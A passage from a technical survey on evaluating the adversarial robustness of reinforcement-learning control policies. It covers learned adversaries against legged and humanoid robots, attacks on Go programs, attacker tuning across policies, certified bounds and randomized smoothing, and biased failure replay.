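where κ sets how much the search favours unexplored conditions. Suppose the model predicts a return of 60 ± 5 on a wet road and 80 ± 30 on gravel. With κ = 2 the scores are 50 and 20, so the search tries gravel, where the return could be much lower than predicted. The method usually works best with no more than about 20 quantities.

Neither search needs gradients or a neural network, so both can be used to compare a learned policy with a simple formula. If rollouts vary by chance, each condition needs several rollouts, or the search will pick out conditions where the policy did badly only by chance. Later sections cover adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely failures, and failure predictors, which reduce the number of rollouts needed.

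The starting state of a humanoid robot with 29 joints has up to 58 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, which is too many to search directly. *Not an Accident* (2026), a study of safety filters (programs that correct a humanoid's unsafe commands), instead searches for a point in space for the robot to reach for. The robot's own controller then moves it into a posture from which the next task fails. The search covers only three numbers, and the robot can get into every starting state it finds.

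### Attacking a walking robot within realistic limits

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used learned adversaries to attack two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. One was a simple open-source controller, and the other was a much stronger one that the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, had used on its robots at underground sites.

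They set the limits from experience with robots outdoors and in tunnels. Modern joint sensors are nearly exact, so the adversary could not falsify them. The robot's estimate of its own tilt is less reliable. On a flat indoor floor it was wrong by almost 3 degrees at its worst, compared with a motion-capture system. Against the competition controller, the adversary had three channels:

| Channel | Limit |
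|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | ±0.5 m/s in each direction, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
| Error in the estimated orientation | ±3° |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so a full reversal took 0.4 seconds.

The adversary lost one point for every step the robot survived and earned smaller amounts for tilting the body, shaking it and pushing the motors past their torque limits. These smaller rewards guided the search until the adversary first made the robot fall. When the researchers instead rewarded the adversary with the negative of the controller's return, it never made the robot fall. A fallen robot scored zero, while one that walked badly kept collecting penalties, so the adversary earned more by keeping the robot upright.

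| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | yes |
| Negative of the controller's return | 320 | no |
| No penalty for survival | 280 | no |
| No reward for tilting and shaking | 650 | yes |
| No reward for excess torque | 720 | yes |

This result matters for any comparison by worst-case return, because an adversary that minimizes return may miss the most dangerous failures if a fall does not give the lowest return.

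Without further restraint, the adversary learned to jump between its extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to its training:

λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖

Each ‖Wᵢ‖ measures how much layer i of the adversary network can magnify a change in its input. If two layers can magnify a change by factors of 3 and 2, the network can magnify it by a factor of at most 6. Keeping the product of the ‖Wᵢ‖ small therefore makes the disturbances change gradually as the robot moves.

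### Push tests, people and a real robot

For the simple controller, the researchers compared the learned adversary with four standard push tests. The robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis acted on its body. The standard tests used a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-force pushes on the same schedule, and a single 0.2-second impact. None of the standard tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made it fall every time.

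Besides searching better, the adversary had the advantage of being able to change the force at every control step. A second comparison reduces this advantage. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and the sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, in 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that could act only five times a second, without access to the joint readings, took 1.38 seconds.

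The competition controller withstood attacks through any single channel but failed under every combination of two or three. In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. On stairs, it turned the robot to face the edge before making it fall, much like the adversary in the numerical example that gives up points at the first step.

On the real robot, the researchers falsified only the commands and the estimated orientation, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. Both in simulation and on the robot, the attack failed when orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees and succeeded when the limit was 3 degrees. This agreement supports using simulation to search for attacks on this controller through these two channels, but it does not show how often such a fall would happen in use.

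The method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot that used model predictive control, which calculates each command by optimization. A tester can therefore use the method to compare learned controllers with conventional ones.

### The smallest force that makes a controller fall

Shi and colleagues then used the attacks to rank three controllers. The first was trained without random pushes, and the second with random pushes of up to 100 newtons. The third was the second controller after fine-tuning against a learned adversary.

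The researchers trained one adversary network per controller to attack at every force limit, because training a separate adversary for each limit would have taken a lot of compute. During training, they varied the limit at random and gave it to the adversary as an input. For each terrain, they then lowered the limit step by step until the controller stayed up, and recorded the smallest force range that had still caused a fall. The fine-tuned controller was the most robust, followed by the one trained with random pushes, and the gain from fine-tuning was clearest on uneven ground.

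This measure is the smallest disturbance the search found that made the controller fail. Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary against the fine-tuned controller, because reusing the old one would have favoured the controller that had been trained against it.

A related experiment shows why the new adversary is necessary. The researchers trained a controller with pushes from the front and back only. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the right. Changing the adversary's reward exposed other failures, such as the body hitting a leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. An adversary tends to settle on one strategy in each training run, so a single run can miss other faults.

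Fine-tuning also helped the competition controller. During this training, the learned adversary replaced random disturbances in 5 percent of cases. New attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees then failed in simulation and on the real robot. Ordinary performance hardly changed. On four terrains, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

### Later work on legged and humanoid robots

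Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, let the adversary decide when to strike as well as how. It can alter the sensor readings and motor commands of a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and it pays a price λ for each step at which it does so:

maximize E[R₁ + … + Rₙ] − λ(b₁ + … + bₙ)

Here Rₜ rewards falls and instability at step t, and bₜ is 1 if the adversary strikes at that step and 0 otherwise. In one simulated run, the adversary did not strike while the robot was on flat ground, but struck as the robot began to climb stairs.

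The researchers compared policies trained with no disturbances, with random disturbances and with this adversary. The success rates in simulation were:

| Test | No disturbances in training | Random disturbances | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

The last two policies differ by only 3 points in the random test but by almost 96 under the learned attack. The policy in the last column was trained against this kind of attack, so its 95.7 percent may overstate its robustness. However, the two policies ranked in the same order on the real robot. In 20 trials on each of five terrains, the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of 100 and the adversarially trained one in 90, with the largest gap on stairs (9 of 20 against 17 of 20).

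An adversary that attacks selectively is better suited to training policies than to ranking them. In the experiments, an adversary that attacked at every step was stronger, but training against it made policies too cautious. A fixed penalty per attack also lets the selective adversary attack one policy more often than another, so a comparison should instead set the same maximum number of attacks for every policy.

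Other recent comparisons of such robots apply disturbances without searching for the worst. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports how long two-legged robots stayed up under a constant force. Adversarial training raised the average from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds, but a constant force can't reveal a weakness that depends on timing. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares 12 policies for humanoids that walk and handle objects, at three preset levels of disturbance with 20 rollouts per task. XR-1 performed best at the lowest level and DM0.5 at the two higher ones, so the ranking of policies can change as disturbances grow, even without an adversary.

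In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents write programs that attack or defend a humanoid robot and revise them after seeing the results. Attacks on the undefended robot disrupted its mission in 30 of 40 runs. One defence filtered out large false tilt readings, but an attack that gradually increased the false tilt got its early readings past the filter and still caused falls.

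The defences also caused failures. All eight runs with a defence and no attack succeeded. But in 30 runs that paired a defence with an attack too weak to stop the undefended robot, the robot reached its goal only 14 times. Neither an ordinary test nor a replay of the attacks that had worked would have revealed these failures.

### Matching the method to the policy and the access

Testers often can't read the weights of a commercial policy. If the policy uses cameras, they can instead send it many slightly altered images and observe how its output changes. *BadWAM* (2026) uses this method to search for the image change that most alters a robot model's planned actions.

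Another option is to design an attack on a policy whose weights are available and apply it to the others. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes 620 physical experiments on surgical robot tasks, in which attacks designed with access to the weights lowered the success rate by an average of 61 percent. For attackers without that access, the study tested only attacks transferred between policies and tasks. Transferred attacks are a poor basis for ranking policies, because they are likely to do the most harm to the policies that most resemble the one they were designed against.

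If any policy's weights are unavailable, the third column of the table applies to all of them.

| What the adversary changes | Weights available | Policy can only be run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen sensor readings, as on a walking robot or car follower | PGD as a quick check, then PA-AD and SA-RL | SA-RL | Many rollouts for each trained adversary |
| Camera images | PGD, then PA-AD | Repeated queries for each image | Gradient calculations or queries at every step |
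| Forces, commands or other road users | Learned adversary with a reward for the failure of interest | The same | Many rollouts, and several adversaries per policy |
| Starting conditions and scene settings, up to about 20 numbers | Bayesian optimization if rollouts are expensive, evolutionary search if they are cheap | The same | Dozens to thousands of rollouts |
| Starting posture of a robot with many joints | Search over goals that its own controller can carry out | The same | An extra movement before each test |

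## Checking that every policy was attacked hard enough

A policy may rank first only because its attackers were weak. Its lead over another policy is certain only if its proved minimum performance is higher than the worst performance found for the other. Such proofs are rare for neural networks, so most published rankings rely on the testers having searched about equally well for each policy's failures. Running the same attack program for the same time against both policies does not ensure this, because the program may be better at finding one policy's failures than the other's.

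### 2,328 attackers for each policy

Andam and colleagues examined this problem in September 2026 by comparing six training methods on three simulated robots. SA-Reg trains a policy to keep its action steady when the observation is slightly false, and Radial trains it on a bound that covers every false observation within the budget. WocaR-RL adds a second network that estimates the worst-case return. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the policy against learned adversaries. Advis, their own method, estimates the return under attack by giving more weight to the ordinary rollouts that an attack would make more likely.

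The researchers attacked each policy with 432 settings of PA-AD, 200 of SA-RL and 144 of Robust SARSA. A setting is a combination of choices such as the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the attacker. Three training runs per setting gave 2,328 attackers, compared with 30 to 216 in the earlier studies they cite. They tested each attacker against the policy in 1,000 rollouts.

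The researchers first checked whether the same settings work best against every policy. For each policy, they picked the strongest 5 percent of the PA-AD settings, about 22 of 432. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings in both sets divided by the number in either. If two policies shared 4 of their 22 strongest settings, the similarity would be 4/40, or 0.1. The measured similarity was low, so reusing settings tuned against one policy to attack the others will tend to make the others look more robust than they are.

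An earlier section gave the results for HalfCheetah. The other two robots are Hopper and Walker2d:

| Training method | Hopper, normal return | Hopper, lowest under attack | Walker2d, normal return | Walker2d, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| SA-ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
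| PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. With n policies, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's ranks in the two orders. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites. On Walker2d the six squared differences add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/210 = −0.83. The same calculation gives −0.71 for HalfCheetah and −0.14 for Hopper. On two of the three robots, the methods with higher normal returns tended to do worse under attack.

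With only six methods, this is no more than a tendency. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.83 would still occur about 6 percent of the time, and one at least as far as −0.71 about 14 percent of the time. The researchers were also testing their own method, Advis, which ranks first under attack on every robot. The reversals on HalfCheetah and Walker2d remain without Advis, with a correlation of −0.9 on both, but the correlation on Hopper changes from slightly negative to +0.5.

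Advis's lead is itself uncertain. On Walker2d, its lowest return was only 531 points above that of the runner-up, PA-ATLA, while the standard deviations were 1,463 for Advis and 1,286 for PA-ATLA. The researchers also chose each method's training settings using the full set of attackers, then reported scores against the same attackers. This may inflate the scores of all six methods, perhaps Advis's most, because it has three alternative loss functions to choose from.

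### Which attackers did the damage

No single kind of attack was sufficient. Robust SARSA found the lowest return in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and robot, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD supplied more than half of the attackers. On Walker2d the choice of attack decided which policy ranked first:

| Attack on Walker2d | PA-ATLA | Advis |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 4,701 | 2,155 |
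| PA-AD | 3,737 | 3,620 |
| Robust SARSA | 1,624 | 3,190 |

A tester who used only SA-RL and PA-AD would have put PA-ATLA ahead by almost 1,600 points, but Robust SARSA, the oldest of the three attacks, reversed the order.

The number of attackers matters too, because only a few of them may expose a weakness. Andam and colleagues calculated the average return over the worst fraction α of attackers, the version of CVaR described earlier, for α from 1 to 10 percent. Advis ranked first on HalfCheetah and Hopper across this range. On Walker2d, it ranked above SA-Reg only for α up to about 2 percent, so SA-Reg's very low returns came from a small group of attackers. If 2 percent of settings expose a policy's weakness, there is a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) that 30 settings drawn at random will all miss it. With 216 settings, the chance is about 1 percent.

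Averaging over all attackers can hide such a weakness even when the search has found it. In a comparison of five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers, the policy with the highest mean and median return failed catastrophically under some attackers. Ranking the policies by their lowest return instead put first a policy that had no such failure.

Attacking the six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or 11 days on a 32-core machine, not counting the work of tuning the policies. Random search may reduce this time. The researchers attacked PA-ATLA policies with 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly drawn Robust SARSA settings instead of the full grid. None of these samples produced a stronger attack than the grid did, but larger samples came closer. The researchers tested only one attack on one training method, so the reduction may be smaller for others.

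### How a weak attack goes unnoticed

A policy can look robust for years until somebody designs a better attack. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report tests of SA-Reg on the four-legged robot Ant, all with the same budget:

| Attack | Year of the attack | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4,292 |
| Random noise | – | 4,986 |
| Critic attack | 2018 | 4,805 |
| Snooping attack | 2019 | 4,079 |
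| Maximal action difference | 2020 | 4,662 |
| Robust SARSA | 2020 | 3,412 |
| SA-RL | 2021 | 2,511 |
| PA-AD | 2021 | −1,296 |

The policy seemed to keep about 80 percent of its return under the attacks of 2020, but a year later it lost all of it to a newer attack. The training did help, since PA-AD reduced the return of a policy with standard training to −2,580, but it helped far less than the earlier attacks suggested. Newer attacks have weakened robust policies further. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists one from 2024 that does this by linking its disturbances from one step to the next.

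The table also shows, even without a later attack for comparison, that two of the attacks were ineffective. The return was higher under the critic attack and the maximal action difference attack than with no disturbance, so those two results provide little evidence about the policy's robustness.

Some policies withstand one kind of attack without being robust. Suppose a network rounds each speed reading to the nearest metre per second. A tiny change in the reading usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But an error of half a metre per second can still change the action. SA-RL avoids this problem because it does not use the network's gradient.

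Programming errors can also weaken a search. Andam and colleagues found one in the original code for SA-Reg, in the part that looks for the most harmful false observation during training. Early in training, the error almost removed the random offset that such a search needs at its start. Most later programs built on that code and inherited the error. This error affected training, but a similar one in a testing program would make every policy look robust. Shared, well-checked code reduces this risk. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents one such library, describes current testing as fragmented, with custom programs and inconsistent procedures.

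### Go programs that lost again after retraining

The board game Go provides an unusually detailed record of defences and new attacks. Testers of Go programs also have to tell whether a defence has removed a weakness or only stopped the known attack, although a Go program does not steer a machine and its opponent makes legal moves instead of small disturbances.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a learned adversary that beats KataGo by making it misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring. This "cyclic" adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs can defeat it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such groups, and KataGo gradually became immune to the adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further,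 and it beat KataGo again.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the original attacker and newly trained ones. The new attackers could run the program's network on any position but not read its weights.

| Defence | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
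| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent at most | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The first new attacker needed only 8 percent of the computation used for the defence, and the second needed less than 5 percent of the computation used for the program it beat. Each defence would have looked successful if tested against only the original attacker.

The nine rounds also produced policies that looked robust because their adversaries were weak. In each round, the researchers trained the policy against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved policy. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the policies they were meant to beat, so those three policies seemed harder to beat than the others. The final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat every policy. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three policies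 were no more robust than the final policy and that their adversaries had got stuck during training.

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker won 81 percent of its games when the program examined 512 positions before each move, but only 4 percent when the program examined 4,096, even after about 1,400 days of computation on a single graphics processor. The final adversary from the nine rounds still won 42 percent of its games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Testing at only one level of search would therefore have given incomplete results for both attackers.

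### Checks before ranking the policies

Two quick tests can reveal a broken attack. A working attack should do more harm than random noise with the same budget, and it should make the policy fail when the tester raises the budget far enough. On HalfCheetah, the most damaging of the 2,328 attackers reduced Radial's return only from 4,054 to 4,028. Radial may be that robust at a budget of 0.15, the largest that Andam and colleagues report for this robot. Testing larger budgets would show whether these attackers can make it fail.

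The worst case found with a larger budget should also never be higher than the one found with a smaller budget. If it is, the tester can continue the search from the smaller budget's attackers.

Next, the tester should tune the attack separately for each policy, using the same list of settings and the same number of rollouts each time. Extra attacks on one policy still give useful evidence about that policy, but ranking it against policies that received fewer attacks would be unfair.

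Plotting the damage against the search effort shows whether the search was still making progress when it ended. Suppose the lowest returns found for two policies are:

| Policy | After 1,000 rollouts | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 800 | 500 |
| B | 650 | 610 | 600 |

Policy A ranks first after 10,000 rollouts, but B overtakes it by 100,000. A's curve is still falling steeply, so B's lead would probably grow with more searching. A flat curve is only limited evidence that more searching would find nothing worse, because the curve also flattens when the search gets stuck, as happened with the adversaries in the Go experiment.

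Swapping attackers between policies can reveal a stuck search. It costs little, because it requires rollouts but no new training. In this example, each row is an attacker trained against one policy and then used against all three:

| Attacker trained against | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 620 | 640 |
| B | 450 | 400 | 560 |
| C | 720 | 650 | 500 |

If each policy faces only its own attacker, the policies rank A, C, B. But B's attacker reduces A's return to 450, lower than A's own attacker did. Ranking the policies by the lowest return in each column changes the order to C, A, B. The tester should resume the search on A, starting from B's attacker. Tseng and colleagues also discovered the weak adversaries by playing every adversary against every version of the program. If a swapped attacker fails, that is only weak evidence that the policy is robust,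 since an attack designed for one policy often does not work on another.

Any change to a policy requires a new search for attacks, even if the change was meant only to fix a known failure. Some of the new attackers should start from the old ones, which quickly shows whether a variant of the same attack still works. Others should start from scratch or from an early stage of training, because they might find a different attack. One Go attacker that started from an early stage found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. This attacker won 91 percent of its games and used 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's training.

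### Proving a limit on one action

A certified bound replaces the search with a proof that covers every allowed disturbance. Suppose a car follower measures a headway of 2 seconds with an error of at most 0.1. Let x be the reading minus 2, so x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A tiny network sets the acceleration a, in metres per second squared, as follows:

p = max(0, 1 + x)

q = max(0, 1 + 2x)

a = 3p − q − 2

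Without any error, the acceleration a is zero. Interval arithmetic, the method used earlier to prove that pendulum controllers fail, puts p between 0.9 and 1.1 and q between 0.8 and 1.2. The acceleration is highest when p is largest and q is smallest, which gives 3.3 − 0.8 − 2 = 0.5. The lowest is −0.5. So no false reading within the budget can change the acceleration by more than 0.5.

The bound is correct but five times too wide. Over this range a simplifies to x, so the true limit is 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent, although both rise and fall with the same reading, and this kind of error usually grows as a network gets deeper. Methods such as CROWN track part of this dependence and give tighter bounds. Even so, Andam and colleagues found a very large gap between such bounds and the largest change that one of their searches produced. Part of that gap existed because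 the search missed larger changes, which a second search found.

Exact methods avoid the slack, but their computation can grow explosively with network size. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* that testers of large networks usually accept approximate bounds for this reason.

### Proving a limit on a whole run

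A lower bound on the return requires limits on everything that can happen during a run. If false readings add 0.5 metres per second squared to a car's acceleration at every moment, and nothing corrects the error, the car is 4 metres too far forward after 4 seconds and 100 metres after 20. If the added acceleration is instead at its true limit of 0.1, the distances are 0.8 and 20 metres. A real follower would brake as the gap shrank, so a useful bound has to account for the policy's response.

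Closed-loop reachability analysis does this step by step. It calculates a set that is certain to contain every possible position and speed after the next step, works out which actions the network could take anywhere in that set, and repeats. Any overestimation in one step enlarges the set for the next, so the set can become too large to be useful long before the run ends.

Loose bounds can still direct a search toward likely failures. *RampoNN* (2025) describes a program that does this and finds failures up to 98 percent faster. The tests involved a water tank and an engine controller, neither of which used a learned policy.

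Wang and colleagues avoid the growing sets by looking for a range that the system can never leave. Suppose the disturbance alone can move a reading at most 0.2 from its target, and commands of size u can move it another 0.5u. A proof for the network shows that its commands stay within 1.4 as long as the reading stays within 1. The reading can then move at most 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so it never leaves that range, however long the run lasts. If the best available bound on the same network's commands were 1.8, the total would be 1.1, and the proof that the reading stays within 1 would fail.

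For a cart that balances a pole, this method gave a result five times better than one based on a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. The method requires a linear model of the machine and a bound on the model's errors. It guarantees that the readings, commands and motion stay within set limits, but does not directly cover the return. The researchers also designed an attack that found failures missed by exhaustive random simulation.

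### Building the guarantee into the policy

Some policies come with a proof because their designers restrict what the network can do. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, use a number V that measures how far the system is from its target state. They require V to shrink at a minimum rate under every allowed disturbance:

dV/dt ≤ −αV

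Here α is a positive constant that sets the rate. If the network proposes an action that could break this rule, a final layer replaces it with the nearest action that cannot break it. The researchers trained policies with and without this layer, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and then generated a separate harmful disturbance for each policy. The table shows the average loss over 50 rollouts, where lower is better. "Unstable" means that the loss was orders of magnitude higher than for other methods.

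| Task | Without the layer, ordinary | Without the layer, attacked | With the layer, ordinary | With the layer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic system | 21 | unstable | 33 | 2,321 |
| Second synthetic system | 82 | unstable | 80 | 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | 7.2 | 172.1 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Small drone | 7.7 | 137.6 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Local power grid | 0.61 | unstable | 0.61 | 8.91 |

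The policy without the layer had lower ordinary loss in three of the five tasks but did worse under attack in all five. In the three tasks where it became unstable, the comparison has the evidence it needs, because the policy with the layer is proven stable. Neither policy became unstable in the cart and drone tasks. The proof sets no limit on the loss, so which policy ranks higher in these two tasks depends on how well the researchers searched for attacks.

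A proof of stability does not guarantee a low loss either. On the power grid, a policy trained by the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues had an attacked loss of only 2.17 without such a proof. The proofs also apply to simplified models with known limits on their errors, and a program may not carry out the mathematics exactly. In the same study, numerical errors made another type of controller unstable on the drone despite its theoretical guarantee.

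### Guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing can be used with networks of any size, because it treats the policy as a black box. The tester adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading and measures how often the policy succeeds. If the probability of success is p, an adversary that also shifts the readings cannot reduce it below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit r applies to the whole run and is the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts. If p is 99 percent, the floor is 91 percent when r equals σ and 63 percent when r is twice σ.

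This guarantee is weak for long runs. An adversary that can shift each of d readings by ε at each of n steps has r = ε√(dn). For a car follower with four readings, scaled to common units, and 7,500 steps, r is 173ε. Even the 91 percent floor requires noise 173 times the adversary's limit on a single reading, and few policies could drive with that much noise. The guarantee also applies only to the policy with the noise added, which may perform worse than the original. Because the tester has to estimate p from rollouts, the floor holds only at a stated confidence level.

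### Comparing an attack with the exact answer

In small tasks, a program can calculate exactly how large a disturbance a policy withstands, which shows how close an ordinary attack comes to that limit. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, did this for a policy that balances a pole on a cart by choosing between two actions. Their program builds a tree of possible runs. At each point, it calculates the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose each action, and it always extends the branch whose largest error so far is lowest. The first branch to reach a failure is therefore the one that needs the smallest error.

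In the case they used for comparison, the answer was 1.6 percent of each reading's range, for runs of up to 15 steps. They then ran three published attacks in 50 trials at each error size:

| Method | Smallest error that ever caused a failure | Error that caused a failure in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| SA-RL | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical point attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
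| Strategic attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The strategic attack strikes when the network strongly prefers one action over another, and the critical point attack uses a model of the task to choose a few steps to disturb. A tester who relied on the strategic attack would have overestimated the policy's tolerance about ninefold. SA-RL came very close to the exact answer in a task with few readings and short runs, but its results on Ant suggest that it does worse in larger tasks.

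The exact method soon becomes impractical. Over 15 steps, two actions allow 32,768 different runs, and 16 actions allow about 10¹⁸. If the program stops early, the error size it has reached is still a valid lower limit on the error needed to cause a failure. The method also requires a fixed list of actions. Krish and colleagues divided a simulated aircraft's commands into 16 combinations and found false readings that caused collisions. The same readings caused none when the aircraft used its original, continuous commands.

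### Orders that remain unsettled

With a proved floor and a found worst case for each policy, the true worst-case return must lie between the two. Suppose three policies have these results:

| Policy | Proved floor | Found worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 700 |
| B | 100 | 400 |
| C | 300 | 520 |

A is more robust than B, because its floor of 450 is above B's found worst case of 400. C's rank is undecided, even though both columns put it second. C would rank above A if its true worst case were 520 and A's were 450, and below B if its true worst case were 300 and B's were 400. An attack that reduces C's return below 450 would show that A is more robust than C, and a proof that raises C's floor above 400 would show that C is more robust than B. The tester can choose whichever takes less work. Sampling error in the found worst cases also widens the intervals, and a later section covers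 how to account for it.

If a policy has no proved floor, its interval extends down to the lowest return the task allows, so we cannot be certain that it ranks above another policy whose found worst case is higher than that minimum. The robot comparisons by Andam and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues include no such floors on the return, so their rankings depend on the searches. A large lead after many varied attacks is better evidence than a small one, but no fixed margin guarantees the order. For example, on Ant, switching from SA-RL to PA-AD lowered the found worst case by 3,807 points for SA-Reg but by only 708 for PA-ATLA.

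## Finding cases where one policy fails and the other does not

Separate searches give the lowest return found for each policy, but they do not show whether the policies fail in the same situations. One car-following policy may crash only when the leader brakes from high speed, and another only when the leader slows twice in a row. A tester choosing between them needs to find situations where one policy crashes and the other does not.

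A tester can find scenes where only one policy fails by running both policies on the same random scenes, running one policy on scenes where the other failed, or searching directly for such scenes.

### Running both policies on random scenes

With shared random scenes, the tester counts how often both policies fail, neither fails, only A fails and only B fails. Scenes with the same outcome for both cancel out, so the difference between the two failure rates is

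(scenes where only A fails − scenes where only B fails) / all scenes

No adversary picks the scenes, so the method favours neither policy, but it needs many runs when failures are rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from aviation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used simulation to compare two systems that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, the older TCAS and its successor, ACAS X. It counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one set of almost 6 million encounters, near-collisions happened about once in 4,600 encounters with TCAS and once in 5,700 with ACAS X, a reduction of 20 percent. ACAS X also had the lower rate in two other sets, by 17 and 54 percent.

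Failures are rare, and scenes in which only one policy fails are rarer still, especially if both policies have the same weaknesses. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found that policies trained with different algorithms on the same task tended to fail in similar clusters of conditions.

### Why replaying failures is biased

Testing policy B on the failures already found for policy A takes only one rollout per failure. But the comparison is biased towards B, because A failed in every replayed scene and B can only do as well or better. Suppose each policy fails in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and four of those scenes are the same. The policies are equally reliable, yet replaying A's failures gives ten failures for A and four for B. Replaying B's failures gives four for A and ten for B.

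Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 100 neural policies for each of four simplified Atari games and used a search program to generate cases in which the policy with the highest average score failed. They then ran 20 similarly strong policies on the same cases. These policies failed in 23.5 percent of the cases in Breakout, 42.1 percent in Asterix, 49.8 percent in Seaquest and 87.7 percent in Space Invaders. In Breakout, a tester who relied on replay would have concluded that the highest-scoring policy was about four times as likely to fail as the others.

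The high figure for Space Invaders may partly reflect impossible cases, since the researchers could confirm only 38 percent of the cases as solvable. To avoid this problem, they choose cases with a group of policies instead of one. They keep a case only if at least one policy in the group passes it, and they prefer cases that most of the group fails. The resulting test can then compare policies outside the group fairly.

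A recorded attack can also fail against the second policy because its timing is wrong. If the leader braked after 40 seconds because follower A was 15 metres behind, the same braking may be harmless to follower B, which is 50 metres behind at that moment. An adversary that reacts to B might have waited until B was closer. If the adversary is a network, the tester should run it against B as well as replay its recorded actions.

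Searching in both directions removes the advantage that replay gives to the policy that was not attacked. The tester trains one attacker against each policy and then swaps them, as in the earlier check for stuck searches. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of crashes in 100 rollouts:

| Attacker trained against | Crashes of A | Crashes of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 50 |

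The first row alone would make B seem three times as safe as A, and the second alone would make A seem five times as safe as B. In the full table, each policy does better against one of the attackers, so neither dominates. B has the better worst case, with 50 crashes to A's 60, but A does better against the attacker trained on the other policy, with 10 crashes to B's 20. The choice then depends on which attacker's tactics are more likely in use. The comparison also requires the two searches to be equally thorough, which equal computation alone does not ensure.

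### Searching for the most likely failure

Most of the searches described so far look for the greatest harm within a fixed budget. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It needs a model that gives the probability density p(x | s) of each disturbance x in situation s, such as how often pilots turn or climb at a given rate. The adversary chooses the disturbances and receives these rewards:

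- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus K if the run ends in failure
- −d if it ends without failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

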